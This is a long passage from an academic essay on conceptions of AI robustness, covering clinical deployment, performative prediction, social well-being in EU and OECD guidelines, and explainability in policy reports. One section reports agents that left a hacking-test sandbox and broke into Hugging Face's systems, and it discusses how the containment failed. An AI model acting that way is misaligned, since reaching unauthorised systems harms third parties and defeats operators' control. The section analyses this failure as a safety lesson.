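Most of the evidence for the system-safety argument comes from aircraft and power stations, but one well-known case involves AI. Around 2019, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Some nurses could assess the images better than others.

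Google supplied a deep-learning model to speed this up. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use at eleven clinics by observing the work and interviewing nurses. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The failure in poor light that Freiesleben and Grote mention comes from this study.

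The model graded a photograph only if its quality was above a set threshold, and it rejected about a fifth of the images. Rejecting dark photographs is sensible for the model considered alone, because it avoids wrong diagnoses. In a crowded clinic, though, each rejection meant that a nurse had to retake the picture or send the patient to a specialist, and a patient with healthy eyes might lose a day to the referral. Beede and colleagues describe a conflict between the model's thresholds and the images that a clinic with few resources can produce. Lowering the threshold would have reduced rejections but probably caused more mistakes. Darkening the room might have reduced rejections without causing more mistakes, but researchers would not find that solution by testing the model alone.

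The study used observation and interviews, which can show what the obstacles were but not whether patients ended up better or worse off than under the old procedure.

In a later trial of 7,651 patients at Thai primary-care sites, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, according to *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons that included disease and ungradable images. The accuracy figure describes the system's own gradings, but retinal specialists also checked every image as a safeguard. A national programme might be tempted to drop this check because there are so few specialists, and its patients would then lose that protection. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, adds that slow internet connections, camera and operator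 problems, and the lack of universal electronic records still had no validated solutions.

### The case for testing components

Kroll and colleagues still count benchmark results and robustness to altered inputs as necessary for responsible design, though insufficient for safety. An arrangement can tolerate a weak component if somebody has measured the weakness, so testing is necessary even when a good result is not. Dobbe's example of weather forecasts, which are unreliable parts of a safe arrangement, seems to contradict Kroll and colleagues, but crews can allow for bad forecasts only because they know how often forecasts are wrong.

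Component performance is also the easiest to measure, because a test set gives a number with a known margin of error within an afternoon. Kroll and colleagues think this is one reason narrow technical solutions persist, and the research literature supports this view. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) write in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system is resilient if people deeply mistrust it or nobody is responsible for it, but they survey only the technical aspects.

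There is much less evidence for methods of assessing whole arrangements. The system safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed one such method, STAMP. An analyst maps which people and components control which others, and what feedback each receives, then searches the map for ways a hazard could arise. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP but treat its value for AI systems as an open question. They also note that little research has examined whether popular measures such as documenting datasets improve safety. A year without accidents is also weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous arrangement can avoid accidents by chance.

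Some in-use targets can be measured, however. The hospital in the sepsis example can count its untreated patients. This count costs more than a benchmark score and comes later, after some patients have already been harmed, which is a good reason to run the component tests beforehand.

Human supervision is the usual remedy for a component known to be imperfect, but over-reliance on the component weakens that supervision. Kroll and colleagues, citing a 1983 paper on automation, write that people who aren't in active control become complacent and lose track of the situation. They return to the 2018 Arizona collision, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. A developer who adds a human reviewer and records the risk as controlled is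 assuming that the reviewer will stay attentive, which workload or habit may prevent.

Changed incentives can make a good test useless. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test correctly showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, but the people who received the result had reasons not to want it. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

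Some technology companies guard against this with an "error budget", an amount of downtime that managers agree to in advance. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the budget is a tolerance that an organisation sets for itself. It works only while managers keep to it, and Kroll and colleagues note that managers can often override it.

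### When the model changes its own data

Using a model can change the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

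$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Here Z is a case, with its features and outcome. In the earlier formula for average loss, the distribution P stayed fixed while the developer looked for a better model. In this formula, P changes whenever the model does, and the bank doesn't know how it will change.

In practice, organisations cope by retraining. They use the current model for a while, train a new one on the resulting data, and repeat:

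$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model that this procedure leaves unchanged is performatively stable.

For example, suppose that the share of a bank's borrowers who default is 6% plus 0.4 times the rate that the bank predicts. (All figures in this example are invented.) The first model, trained on records from before the bank used predictions, predicts 6%. With that model in use, 8.4% of borrowers default. The next model predicts 8.4%, and 9.36% default. The predictions climb in smaller and smaller steps towards 10%, where they stay. The forecast is then exactly right, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no fault, even though 4 of every 10 defaults happen only because of the predictions.

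Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, γ how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β how fast the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 in the loan example and ε is 0.4, so the condition holds. Each round leaves 0.4 of the previous distance to 10%.

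If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, which causes the opposite one, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar happens when drivers all take the route that an app has just reported as clear, which congests it.

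Even when retraining settles, the result may be poor. In the loan example, the performative risk at the stable point is 0.09. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, the risk would be 0.06. That forecast is 6 percentage points too low, but it keeps interest rates down, so fewer people default and the outcomes are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable point and the best one has an upper limit proportional to ε. Here that limit is 40 percentage points, which is too loose to guarantee a good result.

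*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can have the highest performative risk of all, even when retraining reliably leads there. Suppose a song's chance of becoming a hit on a music service is 10% plus 0.8 times the predicted chance. Whatever the initial prediction, retraining settles at 50%. Half the songs then become hits, and the average squared error is higher than for any other prediction.

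Organisations would be mistaken to simply minimise performative risk instead, because it measures the quality of the forecast and not the borrowers' welfare. Take a riskier group of borrowers, in which the default rate is 50% plus 0.4 times the prediction. Retraining settles at a prediction of about 83%. The prediction with the lowest performative risk is 100%, which drives the default rate up to 90%. Its risk is lowest because outcomes are easier to forecast when nearly all borrowers default.

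More recent work concerns models that strongly influence their data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that part of the outcome, like the 6% in the loan example, doesn't depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal. If training also includes a large enough penalty on large predictions, retraining settles in the direction of that signal even when the model's influence is much stronger.

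"Direction" is an important qualification. Suppose the influence in the loan example is 1.2 instead of 0.4. Without a penalty, the predictions would rise until they reached 100%. With a penalty of 1 in Hardt's formula, they settle at 7.5%, while 15% of borrowers default. If the influence is equally strong for every borrower, the model gets the proportions between borrowers right, but its predictions are half what they should be. If the influence varies between borrowers, the proportions can be wrong too.

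Hardt's other result, which may be more useful to an operator, is that two successive rounds of retraining are enough to work out how strong the influence is. In the original loan example, the prediction rises by 2.4 points and then by 0.96, so the strength of the influence is 0.4, the ratio of the second rise to the first. From this the bank can calculate that 6% would default anyway. The calculation assumes that the influence stays constant between rounds, so it would be wrong if, say, loan officers relied on the model more each month. It also assumes that the bank has enough data to ignore chance variation.

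Feedback also occurs outside forecasts about people, in generative models that learn from their own output. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), which shares its main title with Perdomo and colleagues' paper, describes a similar result for these models: retraining stabilises as long as generated data makes up a small enough part of the training set.

In all these cases, the modifier is the use of the model itself. A tester can't fully specify the domain before release because part of it doesn't exist yet.

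### The Hugging Face incident

A recent failure is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the attack. METR's report describes many agents communicating with one another and taking part.

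The agents were robust if the target is skill at hacking, since they performed competently in conditions nobody had planned. But the arrangement failed if agents are supposed to act only on systems their operators have authorised, because the agents left the scope of the test and the containment didn't stop them.

In a clean example of the system-safety argument, every part meets its specification, but here the containment failed. Someone who favours component testing could say that OpenAI should have tested the containment harder, and tested whether each agent stays within its scope. Both tests would be worth having, but testing one agent alone reveals little about what many agents will do once they can communicate. How strong the containment has to be also depends on the agents inside it, so a barrier that was adequate for one generation of agents can be inadequate for the next.

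## Robustness extended to social well-being

On the social well-being conception, an arrangement of software and people isn't robust if it harms the people who use it, even if it works exactly as everyone in it intends. Suppose a video service recommends clips so well that its users watch for an extra hour every night, sleep badly and feel lonelier. The service isn't robust in this sense, even though its predictions are right, its staff do their jobs and its users choose to watch.

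### What the expert group wrote

This conception takes its wording from the EU expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019, which require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. *Trustworthy AI*, a handbook entry by Pratesi and Straccia adapted from the guidelines, calls for robustness "both from a technical and social perspective", because "even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm".

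The explanation that follows is weaker than the phrase. From the technical perspective, robustness must suit the context, such as the field of application. From the social perspective, it requires "due consideration of the context and environment in which the system operates". An engineer could consider the social environment carefully and still care only about the model's accuracy in it. The summary on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page includes only the weaker version, "taking into account its social environment".

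The group also divided its guidance into seven requirements, which treat robustness and well-being separately. "Technical robustness and safety" covers resilience, security, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Under "Societal and environmental well-being", AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations. If robustness already included well-being, much of the well-being requirement would be redundant.

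The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) named only two components of trustworthy AI, an "ethical purpose" and being "technically robust and reliable". Its ten requirements listed robustness and safety separately and had no entry for societal well-being. It justified robustness by saying that "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm", which concerns poor engineering. After receiving more than 500 comments, the group added the social perspective in the final version and no longer blamed the harm on a lack of mastery, so robustness could now extend to harm that good engineering wouldn't prevent. However, the group had already written in the draft's conclusion that the use of AI can do unintentional harm despite the best intentions, so it may have thought the two wordings meant the same thing.

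The draft also treats robustness as partly social. Its questions for developers list three kinds of failure: wrong results, unavailability, and "societally unacceptable results", such as bias. Developers must then say whether they have set thresholds that trigger a fallback plan. Under the draft, a biased system therefore counts as a failure of robustness even if every component works.

The robustness requirement seems to have changed little between the draft and final guidelines. SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a notice for technology lawyers dated the day the final guidelines came out, describes "robustness and safety" in almost the same words as the draft's robustness entry. In July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, the group published its final assessment list, ALTAI, which developers and deployers use to assess themselves against the seven requirements.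 ALTAI puts the questions about jobs, skills and democracy under well-being, so a company that completes only the robustness part will not have answered them.

The guidelines therefore support the wide meaning in their definition of trustworthy AI and the narrow one in their requirements. Since the checklist follows the requirements, anyone who works through it will mostly apply the narrow meaning.

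### Modifier, target or tolerance

The word "social" can apply to the modifier, the tolerance or the target in Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness. The table uses invented figures for a benefits office whose program flags claims for a fraud check.

| Where "social" enters | Target | Modifier | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | Share of claims classified correctly | How people claim, for example once advisers help them with the forms | 3 percentage points |
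| Tolerance | Share of claims classified correctly | The layout of the form | 1 point, because a wrongly flagged family may miss its rent |
| Target | Share of honest claimants who fall into debt | The introduction of the program | Half a point |

Well-being is part of robustness only when it is the target. "Due consideration" of the environment fits the modifier best, because the office checks that the program still works when people's behaviour changes. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also gives a reason to vary the tolerance by noting that a system recommending songs doesn't raise the same sensitivities as one recommending critical medical treatment. A strict tolerance protects people, but the office is still testing accuracy rather than well-being.

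When well-being is the target, the modifier is hard to choose. If it is the introduction of the program, as in the table, the definition tests whether claimants can withstand the program, so a harsh program could pass in a town where most claimants have savings. We could instead make the program's effect on debt the target and let the town vary. But then a program that pushes the same share of honest claimants into debt in every town would also pass, because its effect is stable.

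What supporters of the wide meaning need is a limit on the harm itself:

$$\text{for all } m \in D: \quad W(m) \ge -h$$

Here W(m) is the change in well-being that the system causes under conditions m, D is the set of relevant conditions, and h is the largest acceptable loss. Like the worst-case loss, this requirement measures a level rather than a difference, so a harmful system fails even if its effects are steady. The requirement is sensible, but it is a safety limit that must hold under changing conditions, which is rather different from what engineers usually mean by robustness.

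The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019, mostly treat social factors as robustness modifiers and tolerances. Under one principle, systems should be robust, secure and safe, so that they function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Misuse is a social modifier, and "unreasonable" sets a vague tolerance. A separate principle covers well-being, inclusive growth and sustainable development.

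In 2024 the OECD revised its robustness principle to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire systems that risk causing undue harm. It also called for mechanisms, where technically feasible, to strengthen information integrity while respecting freedom of expression. Information integrity is a feature of public life rather than of any single model, so the robustness principle now includes one social goal, but it does not cover general well-being.

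### The argument for including well-being

The guidelines' reason for requiring robustness suggests an argument for the wide meaning:

1. We require AI systems to be robust so that they don't cause unintended harm.
2. Some unintended harm comes from systems that perform exactly as specified.
3. A requirement should cover all the harms that justify it.
4. Robustness should therefore cover harm from systems that perform as specified, including harm to social well-being.

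Premise 1 is a fair account of the guidelines. In Pratesi and Straccia's version, people must be confident that AI systems won't cause unintentional harm even when the purpose is ethical, and robustness gives them that confidence. The premise is less true of robustness in general. For example, the owner of a chess program wants it to play well on a new computer, but no one is harmed if it doesn't.

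Cases from earlier sections support Premise 2 well. The hiring model that copies its recruiters' prejudices does what its developers specified, as does the loan forecast that causes some of the defaults it predicts. However, supporters should take "unintended" to mean that the harm isn't the system's purpose, even if it is foreseen. Suppose the video service's managers carry on after its own researchers report that users are getting lonelier. They now foresee the loneliness but still don't aim to cause it. If foreseen harm counted as intended, it would be absurd, because the robustness requirement would stop applying to the service once its managers learned of the problem.

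I don't think premise 3 holds.

A requirement can address one cause of a harm and leave the other causes to other rules. For example, the law requires good brakes to prevent road deaths, but a brake test doesn't have to cover drunk driving. A more modest premise is plausible, that all the requirements together should cover the harms that worry us. This premise supports including a requirement about well-being, but not putting it under robustness. The guidelines fit this premise, since each of their three components is necessary for trustworthy AI and none is sufficient.

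Even if we grant all its premises, the argument covers only harm. The European Commission describes a well-being requirement that AI should benefit everyone, and a system can fail to benefit people without harming them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) build a research agenda on this difference. They distinguish between work that stops AI systems from doing harm and work that would help people flourish, and argue that a system can satisfy a growing list of safety constraints without being good for its users. They treat robustness as part of harm prevention, and use the word only for resistance to attacks, such as prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

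There is still a practical argument for including social well-being in robustness, because if robustness is the only requirement a buyer enforces, social harm that falls outside it may go unchecked. This matters more in a contract with one requirement, or in a law such as the EU AI Act, which uses the term more narrowly, than in voluntary guidelines with seven requirements. But the buyer could solve the problem equally well by adding a clause about social harm.

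### The case for keeping the terms apart

*Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as sustained performance when the task or environment changes. The paper, written for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research, says robustness helps achieve fairness and safety. It adds that robustness is often more immediately achievable than those goals, which can be "more subjective and exacting". For example, a bank's engineers might get a loan model's error rate to hold across regions within a year, but people will probably argue about fair lending for much longer.

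Their definition still allows for social targets. They list safety, along with time, distance and fuel, among the measures of a self-driving car's performance. A tester can therefore ask whether the car stays as safe in snow as in sunshine, and could also ask whether a system's effect on well-being holds up when conditions change. In their conclusion, Jensen and colleagues call for systems that are fair and safe and that stay so under reasonable changes. This seems a better way to connect robustness with fairness and safety than making one part of the other. Someone first has to establish that a system is fair, and can then test whether its fairness is robust.

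The order matters because making a bad system more robust can make things worse. Jensen and colleagues expect greater robustness to "set the stage" for fairer and safer systems. But if the benefits office's program is biased against honest claimants from one neighbourhood, it will do more damage if it never breaks down than if it breaks down whenever the form changes. To describe this case, we need to be able to call a system both robust and harmful, which is a contradiction under the social well-being conception of robustness.

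Supporters can reply that such a program is technically robust but not socially robust, a distinction the guidelines' two "perspectives" allow. The reply works, but supporters who make it concede that a program can have one property without the other and that the two need separate tests. The same point applies to the Joint Research Centre's practice of counting freedom from bias as part of robustness.

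The usual defence of the narrow view of robustness also holds within the guidelines, because another requirement covers social harm. Supporters of the broader view can answer that a company can easily skip a separate heading on social harm, but it can also skip those questions under a shared heading.

#### Measuring well-being

Well-being also has no agreed measure. Laukkonen and colleagues note that research on flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and that what makes a life good varies with culture, personal development and circumstances. Two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same service because one gave more weight to life satisfaction and the other to relationships.

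This problem is serious but not decisive. The same paper reports that surveys across several countries have found some common patterns, such as the importance of social connection. It also says that avoiding harm is easier to measure than helping people live well. For example, an auditor can count honest claimants who fall into debt without having a theory of the good life. Accuracy has the same difficulty, since it too is only a proxy for what people want from a model.

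The High-Level Expert Group on AI suggested a way around the problem for recommender systems and virtual assistants. Under the heading of human autonomy, its draft says that the user's well-being "as explicitly defined by the user" should be central to how these systems work. This guards against paternalism, which Laukkonen and colleagues also worry about. But the system would then have a different target for each user, so auditors would struggle to compare two services. The definition also leaves out people who aren't users, such as a child whose father watches videos all evening.

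#### Hidden value choices

Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019) responded to the draft guidelines in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. They asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether it is meant to describe the AI or the people behind it. The same questions apply to a broad use of "robust". If "robust" means that a system is reliable and does no social harm, it is clearer to write that instead.

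They also objected that the group gave no procedure for weighing its principles when they conflict. For instance, the draft called for the positives and negatives of AI to be "evenly distributed". In parole decisions, this could mean that men and women should have the same chance of release, or that men and women who wouldn't reoffend should have the same chance.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for parole, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women would reoffend. A program that predicts this perfectly recommends releasing 60 men and 80 women. Everyone who wouldn't reoffend goes free, but men are less likely than women to be released. To release 80 of each, the parole board would have to free 20 men who would reoffend. To release 60 of each, it would have to keep 20 women in prison who wouldn't. A better program couldn't remove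 this choice, because the predictions are already perfect.

An auditor who certified the program as "socially robust" would have settled this question without telling anyone. Loi and colleagues want such choices to be deliberate, reasoned and, if possible, publicly legitimated. Who makes these choices matters more as the meaning of "robust" widens, and Loi and colleagues also record criticism of the expert group's make-up: 24 of its 52 members came from business and five from civil society.

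Narrow tests also hide value choices, because someone has to decide which labels count as correct and how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable. But readers can at least dispute a report that accuracy stayed within three points, whereas they can't tell from "robust for society" what the auditor measured. Supporters of the wide meaning could fix this by always stating the target, the conditions and the accepted loss.

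### A recommender that stays accurate

The video service from the start of this section shows how the three conceptions differ. Suppose its model correctly predicts 80% of the time whether a user will click on a video. A year after launch, its accuracy is still 80% in every country, but over that year users' average well-being has fallen from 7.0 to 6.2 on a ten-point survey scale.

The model is robust on the stable-performance conception when the target is click accuracy. It may even stay accurate by adapting to its users' decline. Jensen and colleagues distinguish between systems that ignore a change in their environment, systems that respond to it in a fixed way, and systems that adapt by learning from it. If people click on different videos when they are lonely, an adaptive recommender learns their new habits and stays accurate.

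On the in-use conception, the verdict depends on the service's purpose. If its purpose is to help people find videos they want to watch, the arrangement works. If a hospital runs it to help patients relax, the fall in well-being is a failure by the hospital's own standard. The in-use conception can therefore cover well-being only where somebody has made it the purpose, whereas the social well-being conception counts the harm whatever the purpose is.

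The fall from 7.0 to 6.2 doesn't prove that the service is at fault, however, because something else, such as a recession, may have caused it. To find out, the company could pick half of its users at random and show them a plain list of the newest videos. Suppose their well-being falls by 0.5 points, while the well-being of users who still get recommendations falls by 0.8. The recommender then accounts for a loss of 0.3 points, so it fails if the largest acceptable loss is 0.2.

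An average loss of 0.3 could mean that everyone lost a little, or that one user in ten lost three points and the rest lost nothing. If the accepted average loss were 0.5, the service would pass in both cases, although the second would seriously harm a tenth of its users. The experiment could also understate the harm. If people with recommendations stay in to watch videos, their friends with the plain list have fewer people to see, and both groups get lonelier.

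These figures are invented, so they are not evidence of what real recommenders do. Laukkonen and colleagues list "engagement hacking" among existing failures of AI alignment, but they propose a research agenda and do not measure how much well-being users of any service have lost.

If a company did find such a loss, improving the click predictions wouldn't help, because they were already accurate. The company would have to make the model predict something else, such as whether users will be glad the next day that they watched a video. The engineers could then test whether those predictions stay accurate across countries and seasons, as they did with clicks. They would also have to repeat the experiment with the plain list, since people may be glad they watched a video and still be sleeping too little.

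## What policy reports say explainability does for robustness

A test covers only the conditions in which it is run. The video service from the last section could run its experiment in spring and still not know how its recommender affects people in winter. Policy writers often suggest that explanations can help, because someone who knows how a system works can judge how it would behave in untested conditions. But official reports mix this idea with several others, some of which concern people's rights more than robustness.

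### The Joint Research Centre's 2020 report

Hamon and colleagues wrote their report for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) as a new European Commission was preparing to regulate AI. It grew out of a chapter on cybersecurity in an earlier JRC report. They wanted to connect the principles in EU policy with what researchers could do, and to propose standards and certification procedures on that basis.

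They distinguish three levels of transparency:

- Implementation: people can see the operations and parameters that turn an input into an output. Most open-source models reach this level.
- Specifications: people also know what led to that implementation, such as the task, the training data and the training procedure, so that they could rebuild the model from scratch. Research papers usually give part of this information.
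- Interpretability: people understand the model's mechanism and the reasons for its outputs. Hamon and colleagues say that current systems generally don't reach this level.

An opaque spam filter whose developers published all its parameters and training emails would reach the first two levels but not the third.

Hamon and colleagues' definition of the third level is a problem because it includes a demonstration that the algorithm follows its specifications and is aligned with human values, such as fairness. Read literally, this means that a discriminatory filter can't be interpretable, even if everyone understands exactly how it discriminates. It also makes any link between interpretability and reliability partly true by definition, since an "interpretable" system is one that somebody has already shown to work as specified.

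Their account of reliability covers both poor performance and vulnerabilities. To detect poor performance, they recommend validating the model on data from another time and another place. They also warn of "spectrum bias", in which the test data lack the variety of real cases. For example, a tumour detector may do well on obvious tumours and healthy patients but badly on the ambiguous scans doctors most want help with.

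The reports describe four remedies for vulnerabilities. Developers can remove malicious examples from the training data, train the model to withstand known attacks, test it on edge cases and corrupted inputs, or try to prove mathematically that small changes to known inputs don't alter its answers. None of these remedies uses explanations. The proofs require access to the model's parameters, but not an understanding of why the model gives its answers.

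The report ends with four recommendations:

1. Develop a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on society, modelled on the impact assessments in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law.
2. Introduce standardised methods for assessing robustness, which take account of the training data, the type of model and the context of use.
3. Publish good practice on known vulnerabilities and how to address them.
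4. Promote transparency, and design systems to be explainable from the start if they could harm people's fundamental rights.

Robustness and explainability therefore have separate recommendations, and the fourth is based on rights. A government could adopt all four without believing that explanations improve robustness. The report does link the two, however, and elsewhere it states the link much more strongly.

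### The claims behind "intertwined"

Hamon and colleagues call explainability and robustness "largely intertwined" because "understanding the mechanisms of a system is a standard approach to guarantee its reliability". They cite no source for this, but it's a fair description of much engineering. For example, someone who knows the strength of a beam can calculate the load that would break it without testing it.

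The same is true of the small linear classifier described earlier. Anyone who reads its weights can calculate how much an input can change before the decision does. This makes it easier to show how robust the classifier is, but the classifier becomes more robust only if somebody then changes it.

We can also make some predictions about a model without understanding it. Hoeffding's inequality lets us use test results to estimate how often even a completely opaque model will err, as long as the distribution of cases stays the same. Explanations would be most valuable when the distribution changes. If we know that a pneumonia model relies on hooks at the edges of X-rays, we can predict that it will do worse in a hospital whose images have no hooks, before anyone has collected images there. This is the best argument for a link between explainability and stable performance, but it depends on the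 explanation being faithful.

A second claim is about audits. Hamon and colleagues write that explainability "plays a key role" in auditing algorithms, and that an audit can help an organisation ensure that its algorithms are robust, by which they mean "unbiased and resilient against edge cases and malicious input". Explanations probably help more with finding bias than with testing resilience. An auditor might learn from an explanation that a lender's model relies on postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. But she usually has to think of an edge case before she can learn how the model handles it, and an explanation of how the model handles ordinary inputs reveals little about what an attacker could do with altered ones.

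The gloss is broader than the meaning of robustness in the report's passage on mathematical proofs, where a model is robust if adding noise to an input doesn't change the output. A model that consistently underrates women could easily meet that standard. An auditor who used explanations to expose the bias would have found a lack of robustness only in the broader sense.

The boldest claim is that a sound explanation "guarantees" that the correlations a model has learned are causal and not spurious. If "sound" means faithful, this is false. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would show that the model relies on the hooks, but the correlation would still be spurious. If "sound" means that the explanation has identified a causal relation, the claim is true but useless to an auditor, who needs some other way to find out whether the explanation is sound. The claim is also hard to reconcile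 with the statement in the report's executive summary that there is "no strong guarantee" that learned correlations are causal.

Even a causal relation wouldn't guarantee robustness. COVID-19 caused dry coughs, but a model that relied on them would still have become less accurate once the virus mutated.

Hamon and colleagues also claim that certification needs transparency. They would base it on a risk assessment and extensive testing, which would draw on the system's transparency and explainability as well as its performance in edge cases. Their case for the second level of transparency is convincing. A certifier who learns that all of a car's training images were taken in summer knows to ask for tests in snow without needing an explanation of any single decision. The case for requiring the third level is weaker, because it depends on whether certifiers learn anything from explanations that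 they don't learn from documents and tests. Hamon and colleagues add that a model that keeps learning may change so much that its certificate should have an expiry date. An explanation of such a model could go out of date for the same reason.

Finally, people may need explanations to oversee and contest decisions. The GDPR gives people some rights to have a human intervene in decisions made entirely by machines and to challenge those decisions. Hamon and colleagues argue that a reviewer can supervise such a decision only if she can assess how the system made it, and that the person affected can contest it only if he understands it.

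Contesting a decision is a matter of rights. A person refused a loan can have good reason to challenge the decision even if the bank's model is perfectly stable. Oversight is also partly a matter of rights, but under the in-use conception the reviewer is part of the arrangement that has to be robust. An explanation makes that arrangement more robust if it helps her catch the model's mistakes, and less robust if it persuades her to stop checking.

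The claim about rights is also stronger in the JRC's online catalogue than in the report's own abstract. The catalogue lists the report under its subtitle, *From technical to policy solutions* (2020), with an abstract in which explainability by design would "provide guarantee of the respect of the fundamental rights". The report's own abstract only mentions a discussion of the approach. Explaining a decision does not guarantee respect for rights, since a bank can accurately explain that it refused someone because of her religion and still have violated her rights.

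### Explanations that are wrong or meant for someone else

Hamon and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss explanation methods directly. They advise people to analyse the results carefully and not take them as true statements, because the methods can be wrong.

Their example of the rejected scholarship applicant happens to show how hard errors can be to notice. One explanation from the university's system gives the class's average physics mark as 13. Another compares her physics mark with an average of 12.6, which is also her average over all subjects. The figures may refer to different groups of students, or one may be a mistake. Either way, the applicant would easily understand each explanation but couldn't tell which average the system had used.

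They also warn that end users, engineers and certifiers need different explanations, and that an interpretable output may not be an adequate explanation in medicine or law. The applicant wants to know what would have won her the scholarship, while an engineer looking for faults wants to know whether the system gives strange results for schools with very small classes. If the university showed its certifier only the explanations it had written for applicants, it could truthfully call the system explainable, but those explanations would not have helped anyone check its robustness.

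### The 2023 report on automated vehicles

A later JRC report, *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), summarizes an online workshop that 36 people attended in March 2022. In it, robustness includes accuracy and cybersecurity.

Testers treat a vehicle as a black box and put it through a limited number of scenarios, but real traffic varies endlessly. The situations that confuse a vehicle may also differ from those that confuse a human driver, so a test that people find difficult can be misleading. Kriston and colleagues conclude that physical tests are not enough and write that explainable AI "can bridge this gap".

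They then narrow the claim, writing that during testing, explanation methods may be suitable only for checking that a vehicle passes for the right reason. As an invented example, suppose a car always brakes for the pedestrian dummy on a test track because it has learned to recognise the moving platform under the dummy. It would pass every test and might still hit a real pedestrian. An explanation that identified the platform as the reason for braking would be very useful, since it would show that the results don't carry over to the road. But it wouldn't show which of the endless traffic situations the testers had failed to try, and that was the gap they wanted to bridge.

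The evidence for the claim is expert opinion. In their conclusions, Kriston and colleagues cite no experiment in which explanations made a vehicle safer or exposed a fault that ordinary tests had missed. One speaker, Matthieu Cord of the car-parts supplier Valeo, said that somebody still has to interpret heat maps of what a driving model responds to. He said developers can instead build a model that displays its intermediate steps, but this takes extra labelled data and may make the model drive worse.

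Cord also described a model that produces explanations while the car drives. Its developers trained it on reasons people had given for human driving decisions. This could make the explanations easy to understand, but such a model may learn what people usually say about a manoeuvre rather than what made the car perform it.

Workshop participants did hear figures for a defence that doesn't explain anything. Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University had made a Tesla brake by projecting an image of a pedestrian onto the road. To detect such phantoms, they combined four small neural networks that classify an object by its light, context, surface and depth. They reported that this caught 99.4% of the phantoms without mistaking any real object for one.

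### The American and British documents

NIST's risk-management framework makes the more modest claim that explainable systems "can be debugged and monitored more easily" and are better suited to thorough documentation and audit. It also warns that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or secure, although it is hard to determine whether an opaque one is. This comes close to the distinction between making a system robust and making its robustness easier to check. NIST cites no study for the claim about debugging, which is modest enough to be plausible without one.

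UK guidance links explainability and robustness in the other direction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, produced *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (Hackston, 2021) dates the guidance to May 2020. The ICO put it under review after a new data law passed in June 2025. One part of the guidance, *Explaining AI in practice*, states that it is good practice and not a statutory code.

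Another part of the guidance, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation, including one on "safety and performance". This type tells people what an organisation has done to make its system accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Robust here means that the system "functions reliably and accurately in practice". The organisation should explain how it measured this and how it tested the system against attacks and staff mistakes. Someone has to run these tests before the organisation can explain them. The explanation then serves to reassure people, inform them or help them challenge a decision. Publishing it may put pressure on a company to test properly, but the guidance contains no claim that explaining a model's reasoning makes the model robust.

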